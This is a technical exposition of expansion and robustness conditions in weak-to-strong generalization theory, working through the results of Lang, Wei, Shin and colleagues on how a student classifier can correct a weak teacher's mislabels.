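Different bad points may have the same neighbours. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are bad points, and all 100 have the same five good points as neighbours. The whole set of bad points then has only five good neighbours. If these 105 reviews have no other neighbours, they form an isolated block like the one in the previous section, and a robust student can get the whole block wrong while disagreeing with the teacher on only five reviews. The ratio for the full set of bad points is (5/900)/1, or about 0.006, which is below the threshold of 0.11 at α = 0.1. The condition rules this case out because it depends on how many different good points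 a set of bad points reaches.

The informal summary also suggests the wrong direction for the main theorem. Neighbours are mutual, but the two expansion conditions are not equivalent. In the ten-point class, every bad point has good neighbours, and bad-to-good expansion holds at q = 0. But three good points have no bad neighbours, so good-to-bad expansion needs an exemption.

Good-to-bad expansion can also hold when bad-to-good expansion fails. Suppose that a class has 800 good points and 200 bad ones, that 50 of the bad points have no good neighbours, and that each of the other 150 is a neighbour of every good point. Any set of good points then reaches 150 of the 200 bad points, so the good-to-bad ratio is never below 0.75, even at q = 0. Bad-to-good expansion fails unless q is at least 0.25, because the 50 isolated bad points reach no good points. A robust student that keeps the good labels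 will still correct the other 150.

Roughly, the main theorem requires that a large share of the points the teacher mislabels be neighbours of any large set of points that both the teacher and the student label correctly.

### Only the student's own sets have to expand

The definition above does not mention the student. It covers every subset of B, including arbitrary collections of inputs that no reasonable student would treat differently from the rest. The theorems require much less, because their proofs apply expansion only to sets determined by which inputs some possible student gets right or wrong.

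Let F be the student class, meaning all the classifiers that the student could become through training. In the film-review experiment, F consists of the linear classifiers on top of SentenceBERT. Each classifier f in F generates two kinds of set within B:

- its robust mistakes, the inputs in B at which f is robust and wrong;
- its robust non-mistakes, the inputs in B at which f is robust and right.

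For bad-to-good expansion, only the sets of robust mistakes among the bad points have to expand. The main theorem requires only that the sets of robust non-mistakes among the good points expand to the bad points. Each classifier contributes one set to each condition, so there are few sets to check when the student class is small.

Suppose that, in the ten-point class, F contains only two classifiers. The first labels all ten points correctly, and the second gets only b2, g4 and g5 wrong. Both are robust everywhere. The first classifier's robust non-mistakes among the good points are all eight of them, with ratio 1. The second's are {g1, g2, g3, g6, g7, g8}, with ratio 2/3. The class now satisfies the condition at q = 0 for every c below 2/3. No exemption is needed, because neither classifier generates the troublesome set {g6, g7, g8}.

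A third classifier that reproduces every weak label gives b1 and b2 different labels from their good neighbours, so it is robust only at g6, g7 and g8. These three points are its robust non-mistakes, so adding it to the class returns q to 3/8. An exact copy of any teacher cannot be robust at a good point that has a bad neighbour, so its robust non-mistakes have no bad neighbours. The bag-of-words student from the film-review example can copy the two-word teacher exactly. If F includes that copy, q must be at least the share of good reviews without any bad neighbour. The theorem's limit on disagreement and inconsistency then excludes the copy. In the ten-point class, the copy is not robust at seven of the ten points, and this share of 0.7 is well over the limit of 0.425.

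Expansion in this form depends on the data, the teacher and the student. The data determine which inputs occur and which are neighbours, and the teacher determines which inputs are good or bad. If the teacher in the example mislabelled g6 and g7 instead of b1 and b2, its error would still be 20 per cent, but no set would expand in either direction because neither bad point would have a good neighbour. The student class determines which sets the expansion condition applies to and where each classifier is robust.

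This makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it also brings the assumption closer to the conclusion. The student gives the correct label to every bad neighbour of a robust non-mistake, so it corrects all the bad points that a set of robust non-mistakes reaches. If a classifier in F labels many good points correctly and robustly but corrects hardly any bad ones, the set it generates has a low ratio. Assuming good expansion for all of F therefore already rules out such classifiers, unless q exempts their sets. The theorem adds a way to infer correction from the neighbour links and the student's robustness.

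The restriction can also raise the upper limit on c. If no classifier in F is right and robust at every good point, the condition no longer applies to the full set of good points, and c can exceed 1. The increase is small for a useful student, because a set that contains a share u of the good points can have a ratio of at most 1/u. A classifier that is right and robust at 95 per cent of the good points therefore limits c to about 1.05.

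### Testing the condition on a sample

No finite sample can establish expansion for all subsets of a very large population because, whichever inputs we draw, some sets could expand in the sample but not in the population. The problem becomes manageable if the number of different sets is limited, and one measure of this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a class of two-label classifiers is the size of the largest group of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of linear classifiers with an adjustable cut-off has a VC dimension one more than the number of features.

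Lang and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the family of mistake sets generated by a student class has a VC dimension no higher than that of the class. The proof does not cover mistake sets restricted to robust points. Lang and colleagues also bound how far the ratio in a sample can exceed the true ratio for any set in the family. This bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the VC dimension divided by the sample size. It grows as the sets get smaller, so a family without very small sets is easier to test.

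The bound mainly shows that testing is possible in principle. If every set in a family of VC dimension 10 fills at least half of B, the formula requires about 29 million inputs from A and twice as many from B for 95 per cent confidence that no sample ratio is more than 0.1 too high. That is far more than any dataset in the film-review experiment contains, although general guarantees like this often require much more data than a particular problem needs.

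Even when the whole graph is known, deciding whether all subsets expand is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Lang and colleagues leave open whether the restricted families allow a faster exact method. In their experiments, they trained several students and took the lowest ratio among the sets those students generated. This search can miss the worst set, so it may overstate the smallest ratio.

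### Other pairs of sets

A and B can be sets other than all the bad points and all the good points of a class. To handle reviews that the teacher left unlabelled, Lang and colleagues take B to be those reviews and measure how much its subsets expand into the good points and into the bad points.

Shin and colleagues use narrower sets to study which training data help a student most. In their model, an input can contain an easy pattern, which the teacher and student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Overlap points contain both. The teacher labels them fairly reliably from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The teacher is often wrong on hard-only points, which contain only the hard pattern. The theorem assumes good-to-bad expansion from the correctly labelled overlap points to the wrongly labelled hard-only points.

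The error bound has the same form as the identity e = d + α − 2αb, with hard-only points in place of the whole class. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40 per cent of the hard-only points and c = 0.8. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 5 per cent of the correctly labelled overlap points and is not robust at another 5 per cent, it must correct at least 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9) of the teacher's mistakes on hard-only points. If the student also disagrees with the teacher on 30 per cent of the hard-only points, its error there is at most 0.3 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.124.

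Shin and colleagues varied the amount of training data with apparent overlap and found that the student's improvement corresponded to it. This fits the idea that correct labels spread from overlap points to harder ones, but a link between overlap and accuracy does not by itself give a value for c, which also depends on which inputs count as neighbours.

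## What counts as a neighbour

The theorems of Lang and colleagues apply to any symmetric neighbour relation, meaning that if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. Neighbours need not look alike, mean the same thing or share a true label. But the relation determines the values of c, q and the non-robust share ρ. If it is poorly chosen, the theorems still hold but are useless.

If every neighbourhood is enlarged, any given set of good points reaches at least as many bad points as before, so its expansion cannot fall. But to be robust at an input, the student must now give the same label to more neighbours, so the share of inputs at which it is robust cannot increase. The four main relations used in the literature are small changes to an input, paraphrase, distance in a representation, and shared features.

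### Small changes to an input

Wei and colleagues call two inputs neighbours if they share a version. A version of an input is any point within a distance r of an allowed transformation of that input, with distance measured in pixel values for an image. The allowed transformations come from data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each example. Without transformations, the versions of an input fill a ball of radius r around it, and two inputs are neighbours if they are at most 2r apart.

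The relation can be too narrow or too wide. Tiny changes to the pixels link a photograph only to near-copies of itself, so a wrongly labelled photograph may have no correctly labelled neighbour. Stronger changes link it to less similar images but may alter what the picture shows, as when a crop removes the dog from a photograph of a dog on a boat. Wei and colleagues suggest that wider neighbourhoods may explain why Chen and colleagues (2020) obtained better image representations with stronger augmentation.

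Separation means that neighbours rarely have different true labels, which a small μ guarantees. With no transformations, two inputs from different classes must be more than 2r apart, since otherwise their balls overlap and the true label changes inside at least one of them. At most a share μ of inputs may break this rule.

Lang and colleagues do not assume separation, but poor separation still weakens their guarantee through ρ. If two neighbours have different true labels, a student that labels both correctly is robust at neither, because being robust at either one requires giving both the same label.

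### What a larger radius gains and costs

Both effects of the radius can be calculated in one example from Wei and colleagues. Each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction. There are fewer than d classes and no transformations. The radius r is 1/(2√d), so neighbours are at most one standard deviation apart.

The expansion depends on the set whose neighbourhood is smallest for its size. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, this set is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Adding its neighbours moves the boundary outwards by one standard deviation. A half-space containing half of the class then grows to contain 84 per cent, a factor of 1.68. Smaller sets grow by larger factors, so the class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion, as Wei and colleagues state.

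Tripling the radius moves the boundary by three standard deviations. A half-space with 16 per cent of the class then grows to nearly 98 per cent, a factor of about 6.1, so the class satisfies (0.16, 6)-expansion. With the original radius, the same half-space grows by a factor of only 3.1, barely above the factor of 3 that the denoising theorem requires.

The classes must also be far enough apart. Wei and colleagues show that if the class means are about √(log d)/√d apart, up to a constant factor, the unstable share μ shrinks as a power of d. The logarithm appears because the share of a Gaussian class more than t standard deviations from its mean in one direction falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so t must grow like √(log d) for this share to fall as a power of d. The distance is close to the smallest possible, because no classifier can reliably separate classes whose means are much less than 1/√d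 apart.

We can put both effects into the bound of Wei and colleagues, e ≤ 2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1). Suppose there are two equally common classes, each input's true label is the class with the nearer mean, and the teacher is wrong on 10 per cent of each class. The distances in the table are in standard deviations, and we ignore the slight overlap between the clouds.

| Distance between means | Radius r | Expansion factor c | Unstable share μ | Bound on the student's error |
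|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.006 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.067 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.9 | below 0.00001 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |

When the means are ten standard deviations apart, the larger radius cuts the bound from 0.069 to 0.024. When they are six apart, it raises the bound to 0.17, which is worse than the teacher's error of 0.10. The better radius depends on the classes and the teacher's accuracy, so the largest expansion factor is not always the best choice.

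Wei and colleagues extend the example to curved surfaces, or manifolds, because real images do not form round clouds. Each class has a generator, a function that maps points from a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud to inputs in a larger space. The generator may bend and stretch the cloud, but it must not change any distance by more than a factor κ in either direction. If we multiply the radius by κ, to κ/(2√d), the class again satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. Points at most 1/√d apart in the original cloud become inputs at most κ/√d apart, so neighbours in the cloud remain neighbours.

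The radius is small compared with the length of the inputs as long as κ is much less than the fourth root of d. With d = 10,000 and κ = 2, the radius is 0.01, while a typical input has a length of at least about 0.5. This example establishes only expansion, so separation must still be assumed. That assumption becomes harder to satisfy as κ grows, because the radius grows too.

### Neighbours that no sample contains

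In the Gaussian example with d = 10,000, neighbours are at most 0.01 apart, but two random members of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. Any dataset of realistic size would therefore contain no pair of neighbours, and its neighbour graph would have no edges, even though the distribution it came from expands.

A large set can grow quickly even though each of its members has almost no sampled neighbours. A random member of the class is about 1 away from the mean, but only about 0.01 away in any single direction, because that distance is spread over 10,000 directions. Much of the class therefore lies very close to any flat boundary through its middle, so moving a set's boundary outward by 0.01 adds a large share of the class to the set.

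Expansion is therefore a property of the population, meaning all the inputs that could occur. A method that passes labels from one sampled point to the next needs links within the sample, and the sample size it needs generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The student does not need such links. It is a single function with a limited number of parameters, so if it fits the weak labels and predicts consistently around its training examples, standard generalization theory can extend both properties to inputs it has not seen. Wei and colleagues give bounds of this kind for neural networks.

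To check for expansion in images, Wei and colleagues needed a population they could search, so they used BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten groups, such as dogs, birds and trucks. It reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, so it mislabelled about 6.3 per cent of the population. They then took 200 new images per group and gradually adjusted the random numbers behind each one, looking for a similar image that the classifier got wrong.

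For 20 per cent of the images, the search found a misclassified image within a fixed distance, equivalent to an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A set containing 6.3 per cent of the population therefore has a neighbourhood containing about 20 per cent, or 3.2 times as much. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away.

This supports expansion for the full set of the classifier's mistakes, but the definition also covers subsets of that set. The factor depends on the distance cut-off too, and Wei and colleagues may have chosen the cut-off to produce 20 per cent, since the figure is round. The only evidence of separation at that distance is their judgement by eye that the pairs looked alike.

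Wei and colleagues also used the classifier to teach a new one, with 10,000 further images per group and a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Accuracy rose to 95.7 per cent. After they excluded misclassified images from the search that were almost identical to their starting images, the new classifier was right on 67 per cent of the rest. It corrected more of those closer to their starting images. We would expect this if correct labels spread between neighbours, but a search that begins from ordinary images may also find mistakes that are unusually easy to correct.

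### Paraphrases

Small numerical changes make little sense for text, but two texts can have the same meaning in different words. Lang and colleagues define the neighbours of a film review as the texts that a pretrained paraphrase model can produce from it. Taken literally, this would make every review a neighbour of every other, because a language model usually gives almost any text some tiny probability. A precise definition needs a minimum probability for the paraphrase. It also has to be symmetric, for example by counting two texts as neighbours if either is a likely enough paraphrase of the other.

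A paraphrase usually keeps the opinion of a review, so it is a natural choice of neighbour for this task. But the opinion can change if the paraphrase loses the irony that made a review negative, or makes a mixed review clearly favourable. Paraphrases of a review are also about the same film, so they may not link it to the many other reviews that express the same opinion.

As with images, two reviews in a dataset are rarely paraphrases of each other. Lang and colleagues therefore assume access to a "neighbourhood oracle", a procedure that takes an input from set A and returns one of its neighbours in set B. For the main theorem, A contains the bad points of a class and B contains the good ones, so the oracle must take a review that the teacher mislabels and return a neighbour that the teacher labels correctly.

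Their teacher compares how often "incredible" and "horrible" occur, so the procedure can target these words. In their example, a negative review describes watching the film as "an incredible burden", and the teacher wrongly labels it positive. A paraphrase model first rewrites the review with the probability of both words set to zero. The rewritten review calls the film simply a burden, and the teacher gives it no label. GPT-4 then paraphrases a randomly chosen sentence of this text and must include "horrible". The result describes a horrible burden, and the teacher correctly labels it negative.

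The procedure rejects a rewrite and tries again if the rewrite lacks the required word or if a classifier trained on true labels predicts that the opinion has changed. The classifier can be wrong, so some of the remaining pairs may still cross the class boundary.

With one generated neighbour for each bad point, we can estimate the expansion of a set U of good points as

**(share of bad points whose generated neighbour is in U) / (share of good points in U).**

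In the main theorem, U contains the good points at which the student is right and robust. Suppose U contains 90 per cent of the real good reviews, and 72 per cent of the bad reviews have a rewrite in U. The estimate is then 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. Apart from sampling error, it can be too low but not too high, because the procedure may miss some of a bad point's neighbours in U. This assumes that the rewrites are still neighbours of the original reviews after two models have altered them in turn.

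### Does the student treat the paraphrases as close?

A large ratio helps only if the student gives a review and its rewrite the same label. There is some reason to expect this in the film-review experiment, because the student takes SentenceBERT embeddings as input, and these reflect meaning. But similar embeddings can lie on opposite sides of the student's decision boundary.

The rewrites are a good test because they change the word that misled the teacher and keep most of the rest. A student that recognises the general tone should give a text and its rewrite the same label, while a bag-of-words student that copies the teacher will label the original positive and the rewrite negative.

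Without robustness, the expansion estimate does not distinguish between these two students. The copy labels every real good review and every rewrite correctly, because each contains the right word. If U contains all the good points that the copy gets right, the estimated ratio is 1, even though the copy corrects none of the teacher's mistakes. The formal definition avoids this because U includes only points where the student is robust, and the copy is not robust at a good point with a bad neighbour.

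Lang and colleagues left the non-robust share out when they calculated their error bounds because they were looking for expansion. The calculation therefore does not show that the student treats a review and its rewrite as close. Counting how often the student gives both the same label would test this directly, and it would need no new true labels because it only compares two predictions.

### Distance in a representation

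We can also define neighbours using a pretrained network that maps each input x to a vector φ(x), called its embedding. Two inputs x and x′ are neighbours when φ(x) and φ(x′) are at most a distance r apart. Lang and colleagues give this as an example of a suitable relation, though they used paraphrases in their experiment.

The main advantage is that robustness is easy to check for a linear student on the same embeddings. The student computes a score w·φ(x) + b₀, where w is a vector of weights and b₀ a constant, and labels x by the sign of the score. Moving the embedding by a distance r changes the score by at most r times the length of w, so the student is robust at every input whose score is further from zero than that. For example, if w has length 2 and r is 0.1, the student is robust at all inputs with scores above 0.2 or below −0.2, and we don't have to generate any neighbours to know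 this.

The check does not cover expansion. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so a ball small enough to leave most inputs robust may contain no other review from the dataset. The distances also depend on what the network learned in pretraining. An embedding that mainly reflects a text's subject might place a glowing and a scathing review of one film closer together than two scathing reviews of different films. Increasing r would then connect reviews with opposite labels before it connected reviews of different films with the same label.

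Training the embedding on the desired neighbours can improve the fit. Contrastive pretraining trains a network to give similar embeddings to related inputs, such as two altered versions of one image, and different embeddings to unrelated ones. HaoChen and colleagues (2021) analysed this training with the same kind of neighbour graph that Lang and colleagues use. Lang and colleagues ask whether pretraining could also use the teacher's labels. It might, for instance, give similar embeddings to inputs that mean the same thing but that the teacher treats differently.

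### Shared features

Two inputs can also count as neighbours because they share a useful pattern, even if they differ in most other ways. Shin and colleagues use this idea in their overlap points, which contain both an easy and a hard pattern. In their model, each input has an easy part and a hard part, both lists of numbers, and a part is all zeros if its pattern is missing. Replacing the hard part with zeros never changes the teacher's label. The teacher's error is ε₁ on points with an easy pattern and a much larger ε₂ on points without one.

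Written out, their theorem bounds e_H, the student's error on the hard-only points of one true class:

**e_H ≤ d_H + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − d_O − ρ_O).**

Here c is the expansion factor, and d_H is the share of these hard-only points on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Among correctly labelled overlap points, d_O is the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ_O is the share on which it is not robust. The theorem also limits the student's disagreement on all the class's overlap points to 1 − q − ε₁.

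Shin and colleagues, like Lang and colleagues, leave open which points count as neighbours in this formula, and note that c and q depend heavily on the choice. The natural choice is to treat points as neighbours when they share a hard pattern. To be robust at an overlap point, the student must then give the same label to a hard-only neighbour, which lacks the easy pattern. A student that relies on the easy pattern will often fail to do this, so this definition of neighbours requires much of the learning that it is supposed to explain.

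Real data do not come divided into easy and hard parts, so Shin and colleagues estimate which points overlap. They treat the points on which the teacher has low confidence as hard-only, then take the dot product of each remaining point with these. A large positive or negative value counts as overlap. The score can therefore detect a hard pattern even when the two points belong to different classes. If two classes have opposite hard patterns, an overlap point from one will score highly against a hard-only point from the other.

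In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. Shin and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of the student. Across 19 datasets, they varied the share of detected overlap points in the student's training data from 0 to 100 per cent. They ran a similar experiment on nine datasets where the teacher combined several labelling rules and the student was a small neural network.

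Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points, but the gain varied. In some cases the student did worse than its teacher because there were too few overlap points or the detection was too noisy. In others it roughly matched the teacher or did slightly better, and in the most favourable cases it came close to a student trained on true labels. Part of the gain may have come from cleaner labels. The detected overlap points all come from the group on which the teacher was confident, so replacing other points with them also removes many of the labels most likely to be wrong.

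Shin and colleagues got more direct evidence from a simulation with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only points, to which they added overlap points five at a time. The student improved most on the hard-only points, as the theory predicts. With few overlap points, it did worse than its teacher on the easy-only points, because it had also learned from the bad labels on the hard-only ones. The simulation supports the mechanism when the hard patterns are known, but it does not show that the detection method finds the corresponding patterns in language data.

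### Choosing the relation to fit the result

Since the theorems hold for any symmetric relation, we could choose one after training that makes the student look robust. In the extreme case, we could call two inputs neighbours whenever the student gives them the same label, which would make the student robust everywhere by definition.

Take the invented class from the first section, with 800 good and 200 bad points. The student labels 770 of the good points and 70 of the bad points correctly, so g = 0.9625 and b = 0.35. Under this relation, the 770 good points reach exactly the 70 corrected bad points, and their expansion ratio is b/g, or about 0.36. The theorem's argument multiplies this ratio by g to get a lower bound of 0.35 on the corrected share. That is the value of b we used to calculate the ratio, so the bound gives us no new information.

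The opposite choice is to call two inputs neighbours whenever they have the same true label. Every good point is then a neighbour of every bad point in its class, and separation is perfect. But a student that gets only part of the class right is not robust at any point in it, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that student.

| Two inputs are neighbours if | Where a partly correct student is robust | Good-to-bad expansion |
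|---|---|---|
| they are the same input | everywhere | none |
| the student gives them the same label | everywhere | restates the student's own results |
| they have the same true label | nowhere in the class | complete |

To avoid this circularity, we have to choose the relation without looking at the trained student, then measure both expansion and robustness under that relation. Lang and colleagues' statistical theorem already assumes the neighbour oracle is fixed before training. Their paraphrase procedure uses the teacher's two words and estimates of the true labels, but not the trained student's predictions.

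The procedure may still favour the student slightly. The classifier that checks each rewrite's opinion appears to be a linear model on SentenceBERT embeddings, like the student. If so, the procedure tends to reject rewrites that the embeddings place in the wrong class, which the student may also get wrong. Human readers, or a classifier on different embeddings, could check the opinions without this bias.

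The choice of relation can also determine which theorem applies. In the film-review experiment, paraphrases gave too little bad-to-good expansion for the positive reviews, and Lang and colleagues note that another neighbourhood might give enough. If several relations are tried until one meets the condition, that one may have passed by chance, so it should be tested on fresh data.

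## How consistent the student must be

Expansion alone does not stop a student from copying its teacher. Suppose a class has 1,000 equally likely reviews, 200 of them bad points, and every good point is a neighbour of every bad one, so the links between good and bad points are as strong as possible. Nothing requires the student to give neighbours the same label, so it can still reproduce every weak label, which gives it a weak error of 0 and a true error of 0.2.

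Every theorem in this family therefore adds a condition on the student. The conditions differ in how much disagreement between neighbours they allow.

### Three grades of robustness

The strictest condition is that the student gives all points in each neighbourhood the same label. In co-training, this holds automatically. For example, if web pages with the same links count as neighbours and the student reads only the links, it cannot tell neighbours apart, so it labels them alike however it was trained.

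For most other neighbour relations, the condition is very hard to meet. A student that gives the same label throughout each neighbourhood must also give the same label along every chain of neighbours. If a series of small rewrites turns a scathing review into a glowing one, the student must label both reviews the same. It can label every example correctly only if no such chain joins two classes.

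Wei and colleagues and Cai and colleagues relax this by requiring adversarial robustness at all but a share ρ of inputs. Since neighbours are mutual, a single input labelled differently from its neighbours makes all of them exceptions. Suppose that each of the 1,000 reviews has 50 neighbours and that the student labels 990 reviews one way and ten the other. If no two of the ten are neighbours or share a neighbour, the student is non-robust at all ten and at their 500 neighbours, so ρ = 0.51 even though 99 per cent of the class has the same label.

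Lang and colleagues take account of how many of an input's neighbours get a different label from it. In the example, each of the 500 reviews has a different label from one neighbour in 50, or 2 per cent. If we allow up to 5 per cent, only the ten odd reviews are still non-robust, and ρ falls to 0.01. Every input may then have neighbours with a different label, known as adversarial examples, as long as they are uncommon.

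### From average disagreement to a non-robust share

For a classifier f and an input x, let r(f, x) be the probability that f assigns a random neighbour of x a different label from x. The classifier is η-robust at x if r(f, x) is at most η. Setting η = 0 gives adversarial robustness, since every neighbour of x must then get the same label as x.

Let γ be the average of r(f, x) over the inputs of the class. Lang and colleagues get from γ to ρ with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity with a small average can be large. Every input at which the student is not η-robust has a disagreement rate above η. If such inputs make up a share ρ of the class, they alone bring the average to at least ηρ, and therefore

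**ρ ≤ γ/η.**

With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, ρ is at most 0.2. A student that labels only 1 per cent of an input's neighbours differently from the input, on average, may thus fail the requirement at up to a fifth of inputs. The fraction comes close to a fifth if the student labels just over 5 per cent of neighbours differently at nearly 20 per cent of inputs, and none differently at the rest. If it labelled exactly 1 per cent differently at every input, ρ would be 0 at η = 0.05 but 1 at η = 0.

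Markov's inequality uses only the average, so the bound can be far too high. In the example with ten odd reviews, γ is 0.02 and the bound is 0.4, but the actual share is 0.01. Anyone who can sample neighbours could estimate r(f, x) at individual inputs and get a better figure for ρ.

The random neighbour in the definition comes from the population, so common reviews count for more than rare ones. A paraphrase model produces rewrites in different proportions, so the student's disagreement rate on those rewrites may be higher or lower than γ.

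### Robust expansion

The guarantee fails if we relax only the condition on the student. Suppose that every good point has 100 equally likely neighbours, of which 98 are good and two are bad, and that any large set of good points reaches every bad point. Ordinary good-to-bad expansion is then excellent. But a student that copies the teacher exactly gives each good point a different label from only 2 per cent of its neighbours, so it is 0.05-robust at all the good points while correcting none of the teacher's mistakes.

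The student has used its tolerance on exactly the links that were supposed to carry the correct labels. To prevent this, Lang and colleagues require expansion that survives the loss of a small share of links. They call it robust expansion and define it on a weighted graph of examples. The graph has one node for each possible input and a link between every two neighbours, with weight

w(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′).

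A neighbour of x that is three times as common as another gets three times the link weight. The disagreement rate r(f, x) is therefore the share of x's link weight that goes to neighbours that f labels differently from x.

For two sets V and U, let w(V, U) be the total weight of the links between them, counted from the points of U. All the links of U together weigh w(N(U), U). The η-robust neighbourhood size of U in a set A is

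**P₁₋η(U, A) = min { P(V | A) : w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U) }.**

In words, we may drop any of U's neighbours that together carry at most a share η of its link weight, and we choose them so as to leave as little of A as possible. With η = 0 nothing can be dropped, and the result is the ordinary share of A that U reaches. A family of subsets of B satisfies (c, q, η)-robust expansion on (A, B) if

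P₁₋η(U, A) > c · P(U | B)

for every U in the family that fills more than a share q of B.

A short lemma connects this definition to the student. If the student is η-robust at every point of U, then the inputs that U reaches through links with equal labels carry at least 1 − η of U's link weight. This holds because links to differently labelled neighbours carry at most a share η of the link weight at each point of U, and summing over the points gives the same bound for the whole set.

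The inputs reached through equal-label links are therefore one of the sets V allowed in the minimum, so they make up at least a fraction P₁₋η(U, A) of A. Let A be the bad points of a class, and let U be the good points where the student is right and η-robust. If U is large enough for the expansion condition to apply, equal-label links from U reach more than a fraction c · P(U | good points) of the bad points, and the student labels all of these correctly. Lang and colleagues can then use the same argument as for a student that is adversarially robust at most points, with robust expansion replacing ordinary expansion.

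### The limit on η

The greater tolerance has a drawback. In the definition, V can be any set of inputs, inside or outside A, and the total link weight of U includes links unrelated to A. When A is the set of bad points, most of a good point's links usually lead outside A.

Let β be the share of U's link weight that goes to bad points. If we take all of U's neighbours and remove the bad points, the remaining set carries a share 1 − β of the weight. When β ≤ η, this is at least 1 − η, so the set is a permitted choice of V. It contains no bad points at all, so U has a robust neighbourhood size of zero and cannot satisfy the condition for any positive c. Good-to-bad robust expansion therefore requires

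**η < β**

for every set in the family that fills more than a share q of the good points.

This follows from the formula, which is the same in the preprint and in the version that Lang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. If V had to lie among the bad points, there would usually be no V that carries 1 − η of all U's link weight. However, both versions also describe V in words as the smallest subset of A that captures most of the link weight, which might suggest that V has to lie inside A.

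We could change the definition to count only the links from U to the bad points. The robust neighbourhood size would then no longer drop to zero, but the lemma would no longer hold, because all the disagreements allowed to an η-robust student could fall on those links. To make it hold, we would have to require the student to give its good points the same label as most of their bad neighbours, which comes close to assuming that the student corrects the teacher.

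The limit does not come only from the definition. If at most a fraction η of each good point's neighbours are bad, a student that copies the teacher exactly is η-robust at every good point. The copy corrects nothing, so a theorem that assumes only η-robustness at good points cannot guarantee any correction in this case.

If the neighbours of good points are a fair sample of their own class, β equals the teacher error α. It can be only a little higher. If the neighbourhoods of all inputs have the same total probability, the total weight of the links between good and bad points is the same counted from either side, so it cannot exceed the total weight of the bad points. This limits β for the full set of good points to α/(1 − α), which is 0.11 at α = 0.1 and 0.02 at α = 0.02. The student must therefore be more consistent when the teacher is more accurate.

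Neighbours without a weak label, such as paraphrases that contain neither of the teacher's two words, reduce β further. If nine in ten neighbours have no weak label and the rest are a fair sample of the class, β is α/10.

Even below the limit, a larger η weakens expansion. Suppose U's link weight to the bad points is spread evenly over those it reaches. Dropping a share η of the total weight then removes a fraction η/β of them, so the expansion factor is multiplied by 1 − η/β. If the weight is uneven, dropping the most lightly linked points first removes more of them and reduces the expansion factor further. The table uses an ordinary expansion factor of 0.8, β = 0.10 for every relevant set, and γ = 0.01.

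| Tolerance η | Largest possible ρ (γ/η) | Robust expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |

Raising η tightens the Markov bound but reduces the expansion. The only way to improve both is to reduce γ, which has to be well below β for the guarantee to be useful. Lang and colleagues describe the requirement as giving most points the same label as most of their neighbours. With β = 0.10, "most" has to mean more than 90 per cent of neighbours, and with the unlabelled paraphrases above it has to mean more than 99 per cent. Their film-review experiment measured only ordinary expansion, so it does not show how much expansion would remain at any positive η.

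### Consistency from a penalty

The theorems of Lang and colleagues assume a given level of consistency in the student. Wei and colleagues partly explain where that consistency comes from. A student that minimises their objective must score at least as well on it as the true labelling does, which limits the student's ρ. In the earlier example, with α = 0.10, c = 6 and a stable true label, the limit is about 0.058. This explanation still assumes that training finds the minimiser.

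Reducing the penalty for inconsistency requires something like adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for alterations that change the student's label and trains the student to keep its label despite them. Wei and colleagues cite several studies in which this helped, including work by Miyato and colleagues (2018) on learning from both labelled and unlabelled data.

Adversarial training seems to help students of weak teachers only a little. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Li and colleagues (2023) in which it had fairly limited value, both for correcting weak labels and for labelling inputs that the teacher had skipped. It may add little because a pretrained student already treats most neighbours alike, but these experiments do not test this. Students often correct their teachers without adversarial training, but this does not establish that they meet the weaker condition,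 since they may improve in some other way.

### Consistency from a restricted student

A student may also be consistent because it cannot be inconsistent. The links-only classifier in co-training is the extreme case. The linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings is a milder one, since it can give different labels to two reviews with similar embeddings only if its boundary passes between them.

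The published version of Lang and colleagues' paper adds a proposition about the opposite case, in which the student class contains an exact copy of the teacher. The main theorem's expansion condition must then fail, because the copy's robust non-mistakes have no bad neighbours.

The proof does not account for the exemption for small sets. The condition can still hold if q is large enough to exempt the copy's set, as in the ten-point class. The theorem then excludes the copy through its limit on disagreement and inconsistency.

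The general trade-off in the proposition still holds. A richer student class can fit the weak labels more closely, which lowers d, but it also generates more sets that have to expand, which may lower c. Lang and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2021), in which the task determined whether a richer or a more restricted student was better.

### Regularization and early stopping

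A student may fail to copy its teacher even when it has the capacity to, because training does not always find parameters that reproduce the teacher's outputs. Lang and colleagues cite Stanton and colleagues (2021), who found that this happens often and attributed it partly to difficulties in optimisation.

Regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, deliberately makes some solutions harder to reach. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses this for ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising the size of its weights. It proves that the student's penalty can make up for a teacher's penalty that was too small. The result concerns numerical labels and does not use neighbourhoods, but it shows one way a student can avoid learning part of its teacher's error.

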